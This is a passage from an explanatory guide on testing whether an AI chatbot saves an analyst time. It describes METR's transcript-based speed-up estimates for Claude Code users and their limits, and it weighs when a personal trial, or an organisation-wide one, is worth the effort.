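If Marta only wants to know whether she is ready for a phone call about a summary, she can spend five minutes trying to explain it without help. She doesn't need a comparison group for this. If she can't explain how the levy works, she isn't ready. To find out whether the chatbot caused the problem, she would also have to try explaining some documents she had summarised by hand.

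#### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Chat logs contain most of what happened during a job, so another language model can read them and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. METR tested this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used the AI coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the output, leaving out failed attempts and time setting up the agent.

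METR divided these estimates by the time each person had spent with the agent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted only once even if several agents were running, which avoids the double counting in Marta's three summaries. The time savings for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound, for several reasons:

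- When the researcher compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones, they were usually within a factor of two or three, and most were too high.
- The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining.
- The people did some of the work only because AI made it easy. For one of them, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample.
- The transcripts contained only work that people had chosen to give to the agent. Someone who saves a lot of time on coding but spends half the day in meetings gains much less overall.

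METR also asked several of the staff how many times faster they had been with Claude Code on particular days. All their answers were lower than the figure from the transcripts, most by more than chance would likely explain. Given how the model erred in the comparison with human estimates, the staff's impressions may have been more accurate than that figure.

The method could still be useful to Marta. On a logarithmic scale, the model's estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.83, so it was fairly good at telling large jobs from small ones, even though its estimates were usually too high. METR thinks the results can distinguish people who save no time from people who are ten or a hundred times faster, but an error of a factor of two would hide a 20% saving. If Marta tries this, she should also have the model estimate a few summaries she once timed by hand, to see how far off it is on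 her kind of work.

### When a test isn't worth running

A test is useful only if its result could change what Marta does. If she would keep using the chatbot anyway because she doesn't like starting from a blank page, she doesn't need to measure whether it saves her time. If her employer requires her to use it, a test can at most help her decide which tasks to use it for.

Even when the result could matter, small effects are rarely worth one person's time to measure. Halving the size of an effect halves what Marta gains by making the right choice, but quadruples the number of tasks she needs to detect it. Suppose she writes 100 summaries a year, each taking an hour, and the chatbot saves her three minutes on each. Using it would save her five hours a year. To detect that 5% saving, she would need to write about 950 summaries with the chatbot and 950 without it, which would take her 19 years.

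If the chatbot instead halves the time for a one-hour summary, writing six by hand would take her three extra hours, and recording all the times perhaps another half an hour. Using the chatbot for the year's remaining 88 summaries would then save 44 hours. A short trial is worthwhile if she is seriously undecided and thinks the effect could be large. If the trial shows no clear difference, the effect is probably not huge in either direction, and she can choose based on price and which way of working she prefers.

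Medicine offers only limited evidence that personal trials, known as n-of-1 trials, lead to better decisions. Samuel and colleagues found 12 randomised trials that compared them with usual care, eight of which had published results. Only one showed a significant benefit on its main outcome, and it hadn't properly randomised its patients. Several found smaller benefits, such as less use of medication or more satisfied parents. Most were too small to detect a modest improvement, so the results don't show that the method fails, but they are a reason for modest expectations.

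The calculation changes for an organisation. If Marta's department has 200 analysts who each write 100 summaries a year, cutting three minutes from each summary would save 1,000 hours a year, about half a full-time job. Together, the analysts could complete the 1,900 summaries in about five weeks. The department could then learn whether the chatbot helps its staff on average, but not whether it helps Marta.

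The harm errors could do can also justify a check when the time saved doesn't. It matters little whether the chatbot saves Marta three minutes or none, but one wrong figure in advice to a minister could cost much more than the subscription. She can skip the coin tosses and still have someone check the figures.
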